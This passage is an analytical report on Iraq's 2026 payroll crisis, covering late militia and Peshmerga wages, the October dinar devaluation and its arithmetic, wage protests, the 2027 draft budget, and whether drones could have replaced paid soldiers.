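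For a fighter whose leaders had stopped paying him, a late state salary was an improvement. The government's gain is less clear, because the men kept their positions and probably their commanders. Earlier in the year, the government had looked for money to bring more than 800,000 members of armed factions into the PMF and other forces. That number looks inflated, since the 2023 budget provided for about 238,000 PMF members, but it gives an idea of how many men might claim a wage. At 1 million dinars a month each, 800,000 men would add about a tenth to the monthly bill.

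The factions also had a new reason to care about Baghdad's income. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iraq’s Government Admits Difficulty Paying Salaries on Time* (2026) reported that politicians were urging the factions to persuade Tehran to let Iraqi oil through the strait. Iran could hurt its allies' pay in two ways, by sending them less money and by blocking the oil exports that funded their state wages.

The Peshmerga lost foreign allowances for a different reason, because their four-year agreement with the American-led coalition against Islamic State ended on 21 September. They received the last payment three days later, according to Sky News Arabia's *التحالف الدولي يوقف المساعدات المالية للبيشمركة* (2026). The Kurdish minister responsible said the payments had been shrinking as planned and that ending them was not a punishment.

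His ministry asked Baghdad to make up the loss by raising Peshmerga pay to the level of federal soldiers' pay. In October the region's prime minister, Masrour Barzani, told his negotiators to get this written into the 2027 budget, along with money for training and weapons, according to PeyamaKurd's *Mesrûr Barzanî* (2026). Baghdad was already paying the region late. Sari ordered the region's October payroll only on 2 November, according to PeyamaKurd's *Wezîrê Darayî yê Iraqê ferman da* (2026). No Peshmerga are known to have deserted over this either. Many owe their posts to one of the region's two ruling parties, which have other ways of rewarding them.

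### The devaluation of October

On 6 October the cabinet raised the official price of a dollar from 1,320 to 1,520 dinars. The treasury, which sells its oil dollars to the central bank, now receives 1,500 dinars for each, up from 1,300. Two days later al-Zaidi told parliament that the government could instead have withheld part of people's pay as compulsory savings, paid salaries every 45 days instead of every month, or borrowed more.

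Paying every 45 days would have hurt employees most. They would have had eight paydays a year instead of twelve and lost a third of their income, unless the government made up the difference later. In August, when members of parliament warned of such a plan, the government had denied it, according to Alsumaria's *رواتب الموظفين بين 45 يوماً والنفي*. Applied to the whole bill, it would have saved up to 2.6 trillion dinars a month. The devaluation brings in much less, because the treasury gains 200 dinars on each dollar and had few dollars to sell:

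| Monthly oil income | Extra dinars from the devaluation | Share of the 7.8 trillion monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion (upper end of the government's estimate in August) | 0.4 trillion | 5% |
| $4 billion (Oil Ministry figure for July) | 0.8 trillion | 10% |
| $6.8 billion (February) | 1.4 trillion | 17% |

The economist Ahmed Abd Rabbo estimated that devaluation would bring in an extra 17 to 20 trillion dinars a year. That would require oil income of $85–100 billion, more than Iraq would earn in a year at February's rate. Devaluation therefore helps more when the oil price falls than when the strait is blocked. October's wages were late even after the devaluation.

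For a soldier who earns 1 million dinars a month, the devaluation cut the value of his pay at the official rate from $758 to $658, or 13 per cent. But many importers could not get dollars at that rate and already paid about 1,600 dinars per dollar on the street. By 19 November the street price was about 1,710, which cut the value of his pay from about $625 to $585, or 6 per cent. If he spends half his money on imported goods and their prices follow the official rate, his pay buys about 7 per cent less. Being paid two weeks late just once may well hurt his family more, because the rent is still due on time.

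The devaluation made imported equipment more expensive in dinars. A $10,000 surveillance drone cost 13.2 million dinars at the old rate and costs 15.2 million at the new one. For the price of one drone, the ministry could pay 13 such soldiers for a month before October and can now pay 15. As in the invented budget with its sliding dinar, devaluation makes soldiers cheaper relative to drones, though a fall of 13 per cent makes only a small difference. During the slump that began in 2014, Iraq cut its military spending by 36 per cent in one year, but no comparable figure exists yet for 2026.

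The devaluation was unpopular. The National's *Iraq devalues currency as war and Hormuz closure squeeze cash* (2026) reports that an earlier one in December 2020 pushed up inflation and set off protests in the south. This time the parliamentary wing of Kataib Hezbollah asked the Federal Supreme Court to overturn the decision. The group may have wanted to embarrass al-Zaidi, but the devaluation had also hurt its supporters on state wages.

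### December 2026

The year's deficit had passed 36 trillion dinars by the end of September, according to *أزمة مالية تلوح في العراق.. العجز يتجاوز 36 تريليون دينار* (Abdulmalk, 2026). Al-Zaidi was still in office on 2 December, when he held a cabinet meeting in Basra, the centre of the oil industry, while hundreds of education workers sat outside the local education department. Shafaq News' *Cabinet approves Basra funding amid wage protests* (2026) reports that 10,000 contract workers there had not been paid for five months. The cabinet promised to speed up their payment.

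Al-Zaidi's government also planned to add people to the payroll. The draft budget for 2027 gives permanent posts to contract workers and creates 100,000 new contract jobs. It assumes exports of 4 million barrels a day, compared with about 3.6 million in February. One lawmaker estimates that it would still leave a deficit of 50 trillion dinars. The cabinet missed the legal deadline of 15 October for sending the budget to parliament. According to a political source, ministers were arguing over which groups the state should pay and hardly discussing how much it could afford. An autocrat could have dropped some of those groups, but each party in al-Zaidi's cabinet has its own voters and clients to look after.

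### What machines would have changed

Machines would have solved few of al-Zaidi's problems, because no soldiers are known to have refused his orders over pay, and most of the monthly bill went to people who carry no weapons. Iraq had the reserves to buy machines, but buying them would have left less money for food and medicine. Armed drones might have mattered most at Jurf al-Sakhar, where he could have sent them against Kataib Hezbollah instead of putting its fighters on the payroll. But Iran-backed militias have drones too, and Iran, which had already stopped most of Iraq's oil, could have attacked or hacked Baghdad's machines. The parties in the cabinet would also have fought over who controlled them. And replacing policemen would have cost their families a wage in a year when people were already blocking roads to get one.
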